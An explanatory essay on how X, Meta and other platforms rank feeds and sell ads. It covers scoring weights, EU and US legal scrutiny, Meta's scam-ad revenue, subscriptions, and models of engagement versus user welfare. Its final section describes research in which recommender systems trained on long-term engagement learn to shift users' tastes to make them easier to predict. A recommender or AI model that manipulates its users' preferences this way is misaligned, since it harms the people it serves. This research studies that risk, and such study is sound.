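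The same reasoning applies to the weight of 20 on copying a link. X wrote in the code that its weights reflect how often people do something as well as how much the company values it. Suppose a viewer likes 100 posts for every link they copy. Across those posts, likes contribute 100 × 0.5 = 50 and the copied link contributes 20, so likes have more influence overall even though their weight is one fortieth as large. Working out what X rewards most would require the average probability of each reaction, which the table doesn't give.

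A weight is most informative when two posts differ in one kind of reaction. A one-percentage-point rise in the predicted chance of a copied link adds 0.2 to a post's score, while the same rise for a like adds 0.005. An author choosing between a post people will like and one they will forward has good reason to choose the second. Foreground Digital advises its clients to make every post complete in itself so that readers can pass it on without explanation. This advice works equally well for a clear public-health warning and a false rumour.

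Even if many people open a post on X from a link in a chat and report it, their reports should have little effect on its ranking. According to Antipov, X wrote that a negative reaction mainly affects what it recommends to people who behave similarly, and that the reaction counts for ranking only if the person came across the post in their home feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that coordinated reports could still matter elsewhere, for example in moderation or in the data that later trains the model.

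### What happens after the sum

X adjusts the sum to produce the final score. If the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, X converts the sum to a value in a narrow range just above zero, so the post scores lower than any post with a positive sum. X then makes several changes to the score that don't depend on how the viewer is likely to react.

One rule gives newcomers a chance by letting X move a post to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed if fewer than 1,000 people have seen it and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. A formula based only on predictions would tend to leave such posts at the bottom, where X would learn little about whether anyone liked them. With this rule, X gives up a little predicted engagement now for information that may improve later predictions.

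Another limits authors who post a lot. The multipliers in the code follow a simple rule, where k is the number of posts by the same author already placed higher in the batch:

multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^k

When a batch contains several posts by the same author, the first keeps its whole score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. The rule never reduces a post's score to less than 25% of its original value. Because the rule applies only within a batch, an author who spreads posts over a day mostly avoids the reduction.

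X also applies a mild discount to posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, multiplying their scores by 0.75. A stranger's post outscores an equally recent post from a followed account if its score before the discount is more than a third higher. Replies and reposts from followed accounts get the same discount, so following someone gives an advantage only to their original posts. A further step reorders posts for variety.

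Advertising can then change the order again. X's default method separates ranked posts that are safe to place beside an advertisement from those that are not, and it may move unpaid posts so that each advertisement has suitable neighbours. Advertisers' wish to avoid appearing beside unsuitable posts therefore affects where unpaid posts appear, even though the formula contains no term for advertisers. Someone who read only the table of weights would miss this adjustment, which happens elsewhere in the code.

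A separate system decides whether a post may appear. It applies 26 more checks to posts from strangers than to posts from followed accounts, and it uses a spam detector that X deliberately set to catch too much rather than too little. An author can therefore keep getting reactions from followers without reaching new readers. X is testing an "Under the Hood" page that lets some users download a summary of the labels on their account and posts from the past month. The summary can show that a label may have limited a post, but it doesn't include the predictions behind an ordinary low score.

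### Changes since August

X has revised the weights often since August, so the table above is a snapshot. According to one user's reading of the code, the weight for "Not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October and −55.72 in early December, when a like was weighted at 0.708. Each of the first two changes made the "Not interested" weight exactly 10% more negative, which looks more like incremental tuning than a new view of what users want.

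If the December figures are right, a 1% predicted chance of "Not interested" now cancels a 78.7% predicted chance of a like, compared with 86.4% in August. The penalty increased, but the weight on likes increased by a larger proportion. X therefore became slightly more lenient towards posts that mainly attract likes, although the change in the penalty alone would suggest that it had become stricter about annoying posts.

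The same reading describes a new rule for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X labels these posts, and its notes describe a label that stops predicted replies from counting towards a post's rank. That would be a notable change to the objective, because it would separate replies people wanted to write from replies the author pushed for. But the public code lacks the final switch that turns the rule on, so outsiders can't tell whether X is already using it.

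### What the code leaves out

X has published the few dozen weights that multiply its predictions. These are different from the internal numbers, often also called weights, that a neural network learns in training and uses to produce those predictions. X has released the code that trains and runs its model, with invented data and small versions for people to try. It has not released the trained model that ranks real feeds, the records of user behaviour it trains that model on, or the auction that decides which advertisements win a place, although Musk's January promise covered advertising.

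These gaps matter because X could do much of what people suspect without an explicit rule in the code. Critics have accused Musk of increasing the reach of his own posts and of accounts close to his views. Before he bought the company, many Republican users complained of the opposite bias. Searching the code for a rule that favours a named account would settle only the simplest version of either complaint. If the trained model predicts more replies to one group's posts, the formula will rank those posts higher without mentioning the group. Researchers have to look for such effects in experiments and in records of what the feed shows. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, questions whether publishing part of the code will bring clarity, first of all because the Grok model's role in ranking the feed is unclear.

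Published code can also mislead readers about what is running. X's repository contains a complete alternative scoring method that compares each post with the average of its batch, but X has switched it off. Some settings depend on which experimental group a user belongs to. Even careful readers disagree about details. Antipov writes that X removes posts older than 48 hours, while *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds that the age limit depends on where a post came from.

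No one can confirm from the repository alone that X's servers run the same code. In July 2026, Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Hutchinson (2026) noted in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. A useful review would need access to the servers on several dates, because X often changes the weights.

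There are still reasons to take the August release seriously. It is large, parts of it run outside the company, and it contains the kind of incidental detail that builds up in working software, such as a label named "FOR_EMERGENCY_USE_ONLY" and a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that quotes the relevant statute. A company inventing a formula to make itself look good would have little need for such details. They make it likely that the code reflects how X's system is built, but they are much weaker evidence that every number in it was in use on a given day.

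### What European law makes platforms disclose

X published its weights by choice, but the European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) requires every online platform except the smallest to disclose how its recommender works. Under Article 27, a platform must set out the "main parameters" of its recommender systems in its terms and conditions, in plain language. It must name the criteria that matter most in deciding what a person sees, give the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options people have to change these parameters.

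The law does not require platforms to disclose how much weight they give each signal. A platform can say that it considers likes, comments and viewing time, and that some of these matter more because they are better signs of interest. Meta's public description of the Facebook Feed lists many predictions without giving their weights, and TikTok's introduction to its system is similar. Such statements are good evidence that a signal affects the ranking, but readers can't tell from them whether a comment counts twice as much as a like or thirty times as much, as some comments did at Facebook in 2018.

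These disclosures are also of limited use to someone who wants to know a company's aims. Article 27 covers the criteria that order the feed, but it doesn't require a platform to name the metric it uses to decide whether to launch a new version of the ranking, such as sessions, time spent or survey answers. TikTok's leaked document named retention and time spent as its metrics.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets the European Commission demand explanations of how a very large platform's algorithms work, along with internal documents and access to data. In January 2025 the Commission asked X for internal documentation on its recommender and recent changes to it, and ordered the company to preserve documents about future changes. A year later it widened its investigation to cover X's move to a recommender based on Grok. Officials could in principle use such documents to compare what X publishes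 with what its engineers tell one another. But the public sees only what the Commission chooses to report, and companies can have business secrets removed from it.

The Commission's July 2026 finding on Facebook and Instagram was preliminary. At that stage, the regulator has seen internal evidence and explains why it suspects a breach. The company can then examine the file and reply, and the Commission may abandon the finding after considering the reply. Only a later decision of non-compliance establishes that a platform broke the Act, and it can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

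Even a final decision might not identify a feed's objective. Under the Act, a very large platform must assess and reduce the risks its design creates, and a regulator can judge whether it has done so without proving what the ranking maximises. A platform could fail that test even if it built its feed to please people, or pass with a feed built purely for viewing time if its safeguards were good enough.

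### What the American trials brought out

Lawsuits can reveal goals that code and terms of service leave out. Before an American trial, the parties have to hand over relevant documents, including internal messages that staff never meant to publish. In Los Angeles in early 2026, a young woman's lawyers argued that Instagram and YouTube had harmed her through addictive design. They showed the jury emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg set goals of increasing the time people spent by double-digit percentages.

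Zuckerberg told the court that Meta used to have goals for time spent but had since changed its approach. The public record partly supports this, since Facebook shifted its ranking from time spent towards interactions in 2018. But a company can stop setting targets for time spent and still rank posts by predictions that rise with time spent. The emails are strong evidence of what Zuckerberg wanted when he wrote them, but we can learn little from them about the current scoring formula. Lawyers also chose them from a vast number of documents because they helped one side.

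In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. Both companies disagreed with the verdict, and Google said the case was based on a misunderstanding of YouTube, which it called a streaming platform rather than a social media site. The verdict is weaker evidence about the companies' objectives than the emails are. Jurors had to decide whether the companies had taken reasonable care and whether their products had harmed one person, and a company can be careless and cause harm without intending its feed to be addictive.

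New Mexico's case against Meta, which also went to trial in 2026, concerned children's safety on its services and what the company had told the public about it. Documents in such a case are mainly evidence of what staff knew about the dangers, which doesn't show that Meta ranked posts to cause harm. The court awarded $567 million but refused to order changes to Meta's algorithms, so its order contains no official description of what they should maximise. The refusal doesn't establish that the algorithms are harmless.

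A 2024 California law restricts "addictive feeds" for children, which it defines broadly as feeds that select posts using information about the user or the user's device. A feed can meet this definition whatever its objective is, so we can't infer a company's intentions from the label.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, argued that the law violates free speech because choosing what to show is expression. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block the main restriction. It held that whether a feed counts as expression depends on how it works, and that NetChoice could not settle the question for all its members at once. To have its feed protected as speech, a platform may therefore have to show that the ranking expresses the company's own views about what is worth seeing, but platforms usually tell the public that the feed simply reflects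 what each user wants.

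## Who gains when a persuasive post or advertisement reaches someone?

Free services make their money from advertisers. In early 2022, Facebook's average monthly revenue per user was $3.18 worldwide and $16.10 in the United States and Canada, according to company figures quoted in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025).

A platform's advertising revenue builds up from many impressions, each worth very little. When someone sees an advertisement for running shoes, the platform gets paid and the advertiser gets a chance of a sale. The user may get good shoes, bad shoes or nothing. A platform that also runs a shop, as TikTok does, can earn from the sale too.

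The platform isn't paid for an ordinary post, but the post can keep the person scrolling until the next advertisement. The post's author may gain a customer, a reputation or a vote. In the earlier example of the frightening hospital story, the author gets sympathy and the platform gets viewing time. Readers gain only if the hospital is dangerous, while the author and the platform gain whether it is or not.

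### How an advertisement wins its place

Meta fills the advertising spaces in its feeds by auction. Instagram's help page on advertising explains that the software gathers the advertisements whose chosen audience includes the person, gives each a "total value score" and shows the one with the highest score. The score has three parts. The bid is what the advertiser offers. The estimated action rate is how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as visiting a website or installing an app. The quality score reflects whether people hide the advertisement, and signs such as sensational language. The marketing agency Power Digital gives the arithmetic:

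total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality

Brynjolfsson's team, which included four Meta employees, also describes bids as scaled by the chance that the user will engage.

Suppose two advertisers want purchases, and ignore quality for now.

| | Bid per purchase | Estimated action rate | Bid × rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser A | $20 | 0.5% | $0.10 |
| Advertiser B | $5 | 3% | $0.15 |

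B wins with a quarter of A's bid because its advertisement persuades six times as many people to buy. Over 1,000 impressions, A could expect 5 purchases, worth $100 to the platform at A's bid, and B could expect 30, worth $150 at B's bid. To overtake B, A would have to bid more than $30 or raise its action rate above 0.75%. If the quality term is included again, A could also win with a quality score more than $0.05 higher than B's.

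Persuasion therefore saves the advertiser money and earns the platform more from the same space. But the predicted action rate measures persuasion only roughly, because it is also high for someone who was about to buy the shoes anyway. It also doesn't distinguish a good product from a false promise that sells equally well. The quality score could correct some of this, but the signals Instagram lists concern the advertisement, not what the buyer later received.

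For ordinary posts, the company chooses the ranking weights itself. In the auction, each advertiser picks the action that counts and bids money for it, so the bid is in effect a weight that an outsider sets and pays for. Someone who writes an unpaid post can't pay to raise the weight on replies, and has to write something that people will reply to.

### What authors are paid for

Some platforms also pay authors directly, and the payment rule gives authors an objective of their own. X, which shares revenue with popular accounts, changed its rule in January 2026. It announced in *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* (2026) that it had more than doubled the pool of money, which it credited to growth in its paid Premium subscriptions. X now pays according to how often Premium subscribers see an author's posts in their home feed. According to PPC Land, replies and other engagement no longer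 count towards the payment.

Under the old rule, an author could earn money just by starting an argument. That is now harder, but authors still have an incentive to do it, because X's scoring formula favours posts that provoke replies. These posts can reach more people, and X pays authors for views.

The entry requirements for X's creator program also encourage authors to chase attention. An author needs at least 5 million unpaid impressions over three months, or about 55,000 a day, and 2,000 active followers with a paid subscription. TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* argues that such thresholds made chasing attention a rational way to earn a living on X long before the company began to punish it.

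In April 2026, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, complained that stolen reposts and clickbait had crowded out original authors, and planned a permanent deduction from the payouts of accounts that put "BREAKING" on every post. Social Media Today quotes Bier as promising that X would "never infringe on speech or reach". The deduction thus reduces what these accounts earn but not how many people see their posts. It gives people who post this way for the payouts a reason to stop, but it doesn't deter those who want votes or customers, because their reward comes from the audience.

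X has not disclosed the amounts, so it's hard to say how much the payments shape what people write. The change from replies to views is good evidence of what X wants to pay for, but weak evidence that the posts improved.

### When the advertisement is a scam

A successful scam advertisement makes money for the scammer and the platform at the user's expense. In November 2025, Reuters began publishing stories based on internal Meta documents about such advertising. *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, from The Pulitzer Prizes, reprints these stories.

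In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. That total includes advertisements for illegal casinos and banned medical products, so not all of it comes from fraud. Meta also estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning those with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

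Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it had counted many legitimate advertisements. He said the company had later found that the true number was lower, but declined to give it. The estimate is therefore better evidence of what managers believed when they made their decisions than of what Meta earned.

Meta's software estimates the chance that each advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, the company banned an advertiser only if that estimate was at least 95%. Suspected advertisers below that threshold could stay in the auction but faced a "penalty bid", which made them pay more to win. Reuters does not give the formula, but the example above shows how such a penalty could work. If Meta suspected Advertiser B and counted only half its bid, B's score would fall from $0.15 to $0.075 and A would win. B could win the space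 back by bidding more than $6.67 per purchase. The penalty therefore either keeps the scam out of that space or increases Meta's income from it.

Stone said the penalty was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. If so, it was not a scheme to earn more from fraud, but it did let Meta go on taking money from advertisers it considered probable criminals. Users who clicked on one scam were also likely to see more, because the system personalises advertisements by past interest, so the people most easily persuaded by scams would see the most of them.

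Other documents show Meta weighing enforcement against revenue. In the first half of 2025, the team that vets suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, while the advertisements with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. Meta planned to reduce the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027, but staff worried that a sudden drop would disrupt its business projections.

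The strongest evidence of a conflict concerns China, where businesses may advertise to foreigners on Meta's platforms. In 2024 Meta calculated that 19% of its Chinese revenue came from scams and other banned advertisements. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Then, after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", in the words of one document, Meta asked the team to pause its work and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Defining banned advertisements too broadly could have inflated all three percentages, but would not easily explain the fall and later rise. Meta was evidently able to halve the share within months, but did not keep it down. Stone said that the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

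Checking the identity of every advertiser would have cost Meta about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of its revenue, according to The Next Web (2026). In Japan, where Meta feared that the government would require such checks, staff searched its public advertising library and removed the scams they found. According to a memo quoted by Carrier Management (2025), the searches turned up fewer than 100 scams in a week and none in the last four days. Japan did not require the checks, and Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators. Finding few scams in the library is therefore poor evidence of how many reach users.

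### Lawsuits and a European finding

Santa Clara County in California sued Meta over scam advertising in May 2026 (Insurance Journal, *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). In October, Rhode Island became the first state to do so. Its Attorney General's Office alleges in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* that Meta's design and targeting tools helped fraudsters find the people most likely to respond. Both complaints draw on the documents Reuters obtained, so they don't independently confirm the figures. Meta called the Rhode Island suit "unfounded" and pointed to more than 159 million scam advertisements it had removed in a year (Horwitz and Paul, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*, 2026), but that count doesn't show how many remained.

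On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from scam advertisements. Investigators used Meta's replies, complaints from national regulators and public evidence, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The finding is therefore more independent of Reuters than the lawsuits are. But it concerns how Meta assessed and reduced the risk, and does not determine whether revenue was the reason for the failure. Meta "firmly" rejected the finding, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

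The possible fine matters more for Meta's incentives than the wording of the finding. Meta's revenue in 2025 exceeded $200 billion, so the maximum fine of 6% of revenue would be more than $12 billion, far above the $1 billion in penalties it once expected. Horwitz and Paul also report that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by nearly all American states that it designed its platforms to addict children. Tolerating scams looks profitable only while the likely penalties stay well below the revenue from scams, and that is now much less certain.

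### When users can leave

A platform that annoys its users risks losing them and the revenue from the advertisements they would have seen, so even a platform that cares only about profit has a reason to care about quality. For example, a group of Facebook users who got more clickbait were less active two years later.

Pandora, an American internet radio service, tested the same idea with advertising. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a 21-month experiment with almost 35 million listeners. Pandora randomly assigned them to three, four or six interruptions an hour, averaging one, one and a half or two advertisements each. Some slots had no advertiser, but the group assigned the most advertising still heard more than twice as much as the group assigned the least.

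People who heard more advertisements listened for fewer hours and on fewer days, and were less likely to be listening at all by the final month. Users reacted slowly, so the effect was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have found.

Advertising seems to bother people less on Facebook. Since 2013, the company has shown no advertisements in the main feed to a random 0.5% of users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked 53,083 people, some from this group and some who saw advertisements as usual, whether they would give up Facebook for a month for an amount between $5 and $100. A small random sample of those who accepted received a real offer. The median amount people wanted was $31.95 in the group without advertisements and $31.04 in the group with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. People who saw advertisements spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, but their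 accounts were, if anything, slightly older, so there was no sign that advertising drove them to quit.

This is good evidence that ordinary advertising does not make Facebook much less valuable to a typical user. Advertising could still reduce that value modestly, because the study could reliably detect only a difference of $3.18 a month or more, which happens to equal Facebook's average worldwide revenue per user. The median also does not reflect harm to a minority, since it would hardly move if one user in a thousand lost their savings to a fraudulent advertisement.

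The threat that users will leave works best against faults that many of them notice and blame on the service, such as too many interruptions. It works badly against scams, whose victims are few and may blame the scammer or themselves. Meta's priorities followed this pattern in 2022, when it classed scam advertisements as a "low severity" problem. It told staff to focus on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and big brands, because those scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers.

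### Do subscriptions give better incentives?

Critics of advertising often argue, with good reason, that services should charge their users instead. A subscriber who pays a flat fee brings in the same amount whether they watch for two hours a month or forty, but the service has to persuade them at renewal that the fee was worth paying. If the service carries no advertisements, it also can't profit from scam advertisements.

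Many services sell both advertising and subscriptions. On Pandora, more advertising led more people to buy the version without it, so the company gained some subscribers by annoying its non-paying listeners. A later experiment there, reported in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, varied the number of advertisements for more than seven million users over 18 months. Subscriptions settled at a new level in less than six months, while listening took more than a year. Results at six months would therefore have shown the full gain in subscriptions but only part of the fall in listening.

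The experiment also tested whether Pandora could profit by giving different listeners different amounts of advertising. Goli and colleagues report that shifting advertisements between users can raise subscription profits without lowering advertising profits, though it may reduce listeners' welfare. Because Pandora sold subscriptions, it had a reason to find out which listeners it would be most profitable to annoy with advertisements. Chatbot platforms may face similar choices. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a platform that can recover the benefit of useful advertisements through its subscription price.

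Even a service that sells only subscriptions may rank by viewing time if people who watch more are less likely to cancel. But the most profitable subscriber may be someone who never uses the service and has forgotten to cancel.

The effect of a platform's revenue source on what it allows is also uncertain. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (2021) models a platform funded by either advertising or user fees. With advertising, the platform wants the largest possible audience, so removing extreme posts is profitable only if the moderate users it attracts outnumber the users it drives away. With fees, the platform must also consider how much users will pay, and the keenest readers of extreme posts might pay a lot. X relies on both advertisers and subscribers, and it uses its subscription growth to reward authors for getting subscribers' attention.

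The claim is strongest for a service that sells only subscriptions and makes them easy to cancel. Subscriptions remove the incentive to sell users' attention to the highest bidder, but they don't ensure that the service ranks content by what users would choose on reflection.

### Owners and governments

Some platform owners may want influence more than money. A party or government can bid in the ad auction or publish posts like anyone else, but the more serious accusation is that whoever controls the ranking uses it to favour one side.

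The Chinese advertising case offers relatively good evidence of an owner's intervention. An internal document links Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, to a change in enforcement, and the figures shifted afterwards. But Meta disputes what he asked for, and the motive appears to have been commercial rather than political.

The evidence about Elon Musk is weaker. In February 2023, press accounts based on unnamed Twitter employees said engineers had multiplied the reach of his posts by 1,000 after President Biden's post about the Super Bowl got more views than Musk's. Musk denied it. The accounts are specific enough to take seriously, but the code X published in August 2026 can't confirm or refute them because it describes a system built three years later.

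Favouring Musk's own posts would also differ from favouring a party. The ranking formula alone can give one party more reach than another, without an order from the owner. An experiment on how X's feed affects political views can measure the effect of the ranking, but not whether anyone intended it.

The worry about TikTok was that the Chinese government could use ByteDance to influence Americans. When the company challenged the 2024 law in court, the American government based its case on what China could do and acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. That risk may justify a precaution, but it isn't evidence that anyone manipulated the feed. The joint venture that now retrains the algorithm and decides what to moderate has much the same power. An accusation that its investors misuse that power would also need evidence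 of actual manipulation, such as a dated instruction followed by a change in the ranking.

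## Why can a system that predicts behaviour well still serve people badly?

A feed can serve its users badly even if the company behind it wants only to make them happy and its models predict every click correctly. People sometimes do things they would rather not do, so a correct prediction may lead the company to give them more of what they regret. The behaviour the company measures may also be a poor sign of what people value. And a system optimised for engagement over months can increase it by changing what people want.

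Researchers have modelled each problem mathematically. The models show how it could arise, but they can't show how common it is on real platforms.

### Acting against one's own wishes

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. When a guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps, the host assumes the guest is enjoying them and refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away.

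Their model splits a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's judgement as the user's real interest. The user looks at one item after another, and four numbers describe the visit:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is still interested.
- W is what the user could have gained by spending the same time on something else.
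- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants to continue.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which then goes straight on to the next one. The researchers call this "moreishness".

A visit has two parts. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of these brings a net gain of v − W. The user would now like to leave, but can do so only when an item fails to tempt the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts gives:

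expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A higher p raises the first quantity and lowers the second. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if the expected welfare of a visit is negative.

Suppose W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.8, so the user wants five items and gains 2 from each. The company then makes the feed more moreish and changes nothing else.

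| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A company that watched only the middle column would see consumption nearly triple and conclude that people liked each version more than the last, until users suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises consumption leaves the user with no net benefit. Here that setting is p = 10/11, where consumption is 15 items and welfare is zero.

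Better content can lengthen visits too. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 8/9, the user also looks at nine items on average, but welfare rises to 18, compared with 6 for the moreish feed with the same average. A perfect forecast of average visit length would be the same for both feeds, so the company can't tell from more accurate predictions which one it has built.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because tempting items may also be more valuable. Suppose that v = 3 + p in the same example. The user is then best off when p is about 0.55, while consumption peaks when p is about 0.94. A company that starts with a dull feed would be right at first to treat rising engagement as good news, but it couldn't tell from the engagement figures when to stop making the feed more tempting.

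Engagement can be a misleading measure even when the impulsive self plays no part. A long series of instructional videos keeps people watching longer than one short video that answers the question, though each video is worth less. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, maximising engagement works nearly as well as maximising welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. They suggest asking people how long they wanted to stay and comparing the answers with how long they stayed. In the third row of the table, users would say they wanted five items, and the logs would record nine. But simply minimising this gap would be a mistake, because it is also zero for someone who never opens the app.

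Users might try to solve the problem themselves by refusing tempting items. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out what this would take. One of his examples is a person who wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose this person listens for 10 minutes once the singer's songs start, and for 4 minutes when calm music is played. A system that maximises listening time will choose calm music only if the person refuses the singer more than 60% of the time, because at 60% the singer's songs average 0.4 × 10 = 4 minutes of listening, the same as calm music.

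Refusing a recommendation means giving up a little enjoyment now for better recommendations later. This is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead, and Shirali proves that everyone else ends up with what suits the system's objective. He also finds that users need to look much less far ahead if they can signal disinterest in a way that takes a little effort, such as an extra click.

### Counting the wrong behaviour

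Choosing how much weight to give each reaction would be difficult even if people always acted as they wished, because some reactions reveal much more than others. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) compares reactions on three properties. Value-faithfulness is how much more likely a person is to react in that way to an item they value than to one they value less. Noise is the error in the system's prediction of the reaction, which tends to be larger when the system has few past examples to learn from. Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for producers to manipulate people into the reaction.

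In their model, two producers compete for the top place in one user's feed, and one of them has the better item. The weights that most often put the better item first follow a simple rule:

best weight is proportional to value-faithfulness ÷ variance of the prediction

Suppose saving a post has a value-faithfulness of 0.4 and a variance of 4, while clicking has a value-faithfulness of 0.2 and a variance of 1. The rule divides value-faithfulness by variance, which gives 0.1 for a save and 0.2 for a click. The click gets twice the weight, although it is half as faithful, because the system can predict it much better. This is a respectable reason for using clicks, and it helps explain why platforms don't rank by predicted survey answers alone, since those predictions can be very noisy.

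In the same model, better prediction helps when the weights favour the better item. Let d be the average lead the weights give that item, and s the standard deviation of the noise in that lead. The noise follows a bell curve, so the better item comes first with probability Φ(d/s), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If d equals s, the probability is 84%, and halving the noise raises it to 98%.

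Milli and colleagues assume that every reaction indicates positive value, since a designer can reverse the sign of one that doesn't. But a company may not notice that a reaction is misleading, as clicks on the toenail-fungus advertisements were. If such clicks dominate the score, d is negative, and more accurate prediction, which would improve a feed with good weights, makes the feed worse. With d = −s, the better item comes first only 16% of the time, and halving the noise reduces this to 2%.

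In this model, gaming harms producers but not users. Both producers put the same effort into manipulation, so their efforts cancel out and the order of their items stays the same. Easily gamed reactions therefore waste producers' money without changing the best weights for the user. This result assumes that manipulation costs both producers the same and doesn't change the value of their items. When European parties told Facebook they had become more negative, they were describing a change in the posts themselves, which the model leaves out. The result is therefore a poor reason for a real platform to ignore gaming.

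The researchers then applied the rule to Facebook, using a dataset of about 70 million publicly shared web links. Facebook had added random noise to the counts to protect privacy. The researchers looked at six reactions (like, love, haha, wow, sorry and anger). For each month of 2017, they calculated weights and used them to rank the following month's links that had at least 100,000 views. They compared three sets of weights: their own, a set based on value-faithfulness alone, and Facebook's, which gave emoji reactions a fivefold weight.

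The weights that favoured "love" and "wow" produced the most user value of the three sets. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from higher-quality sites, although the weights did not target either.

The result for user value is weaker because the researchers had to assume what users valued. They counted a "love" as one unit of value and weighted every other reaction by its correlation with "love". A popular link tends to collect more of every reaction, so these correlations partly measure popularity. The results on misinformation and site quality are more convincing because they rely on fact-checkers and expert ratings. But the study re-ranked old data in the same order for everyone, so no one saw the new rankings and producers could not respond to them.

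### Changing what people want

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. The incentive to change users exists whenever doing so would improve the score. It stays hidden if the training method gives the system no way to learn from it, as when training rewards only the immediate reaction to each item. Changing the training method can then reveal the incentive, even if the objective stays the same.

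In one experiment, a program played a simple game in which it repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses half a point now and adds a full point in the next round. A program trained only on its immediate reward should always defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did. The researchers then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperators tended to score better because of their own earlier choices, so they survived and spread. In large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although each one's training still rewarded only the current round.

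The team also built a toy news recommender. Its simulated readers grew more interested in the topics it showed them, and their loyalty depended on how much the top article interested them. Training that copied the best-performing recommenders made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way changed their readers more than equally accurate ones trained without copying. Moving programs between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the simple game but failed in the news recommender.

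Companies do something similar when they run an A/B test for weeks and keep the version whose users come back most. A version could win partly by changing its users, even if every prediction in its scoring formula concerns the next few seconds. Krueger and colleagues didn't test this, but their results mean that a feed may still have an incentive to shape its users when its formula contains only short-term predictions.

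Some recommenders directly optimise long-term engagement using reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training that maximises total reward over many steps. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated how this could change users' tastes. They represented each user's taste as a point on a circle, and users engaged more with items close to that point. Users chose less randomly in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from users whose tastes lay there.

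A recommender trained on immediate engagement moved users towards one such area. One trained on long-term engagement moved them much further and gathered them there. The researchers then scored the items that users chose in three ways:

| Tastes used to score the items | Trained on immediate engagement | Trained on long-term engagement | Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
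| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes they would have developed with random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

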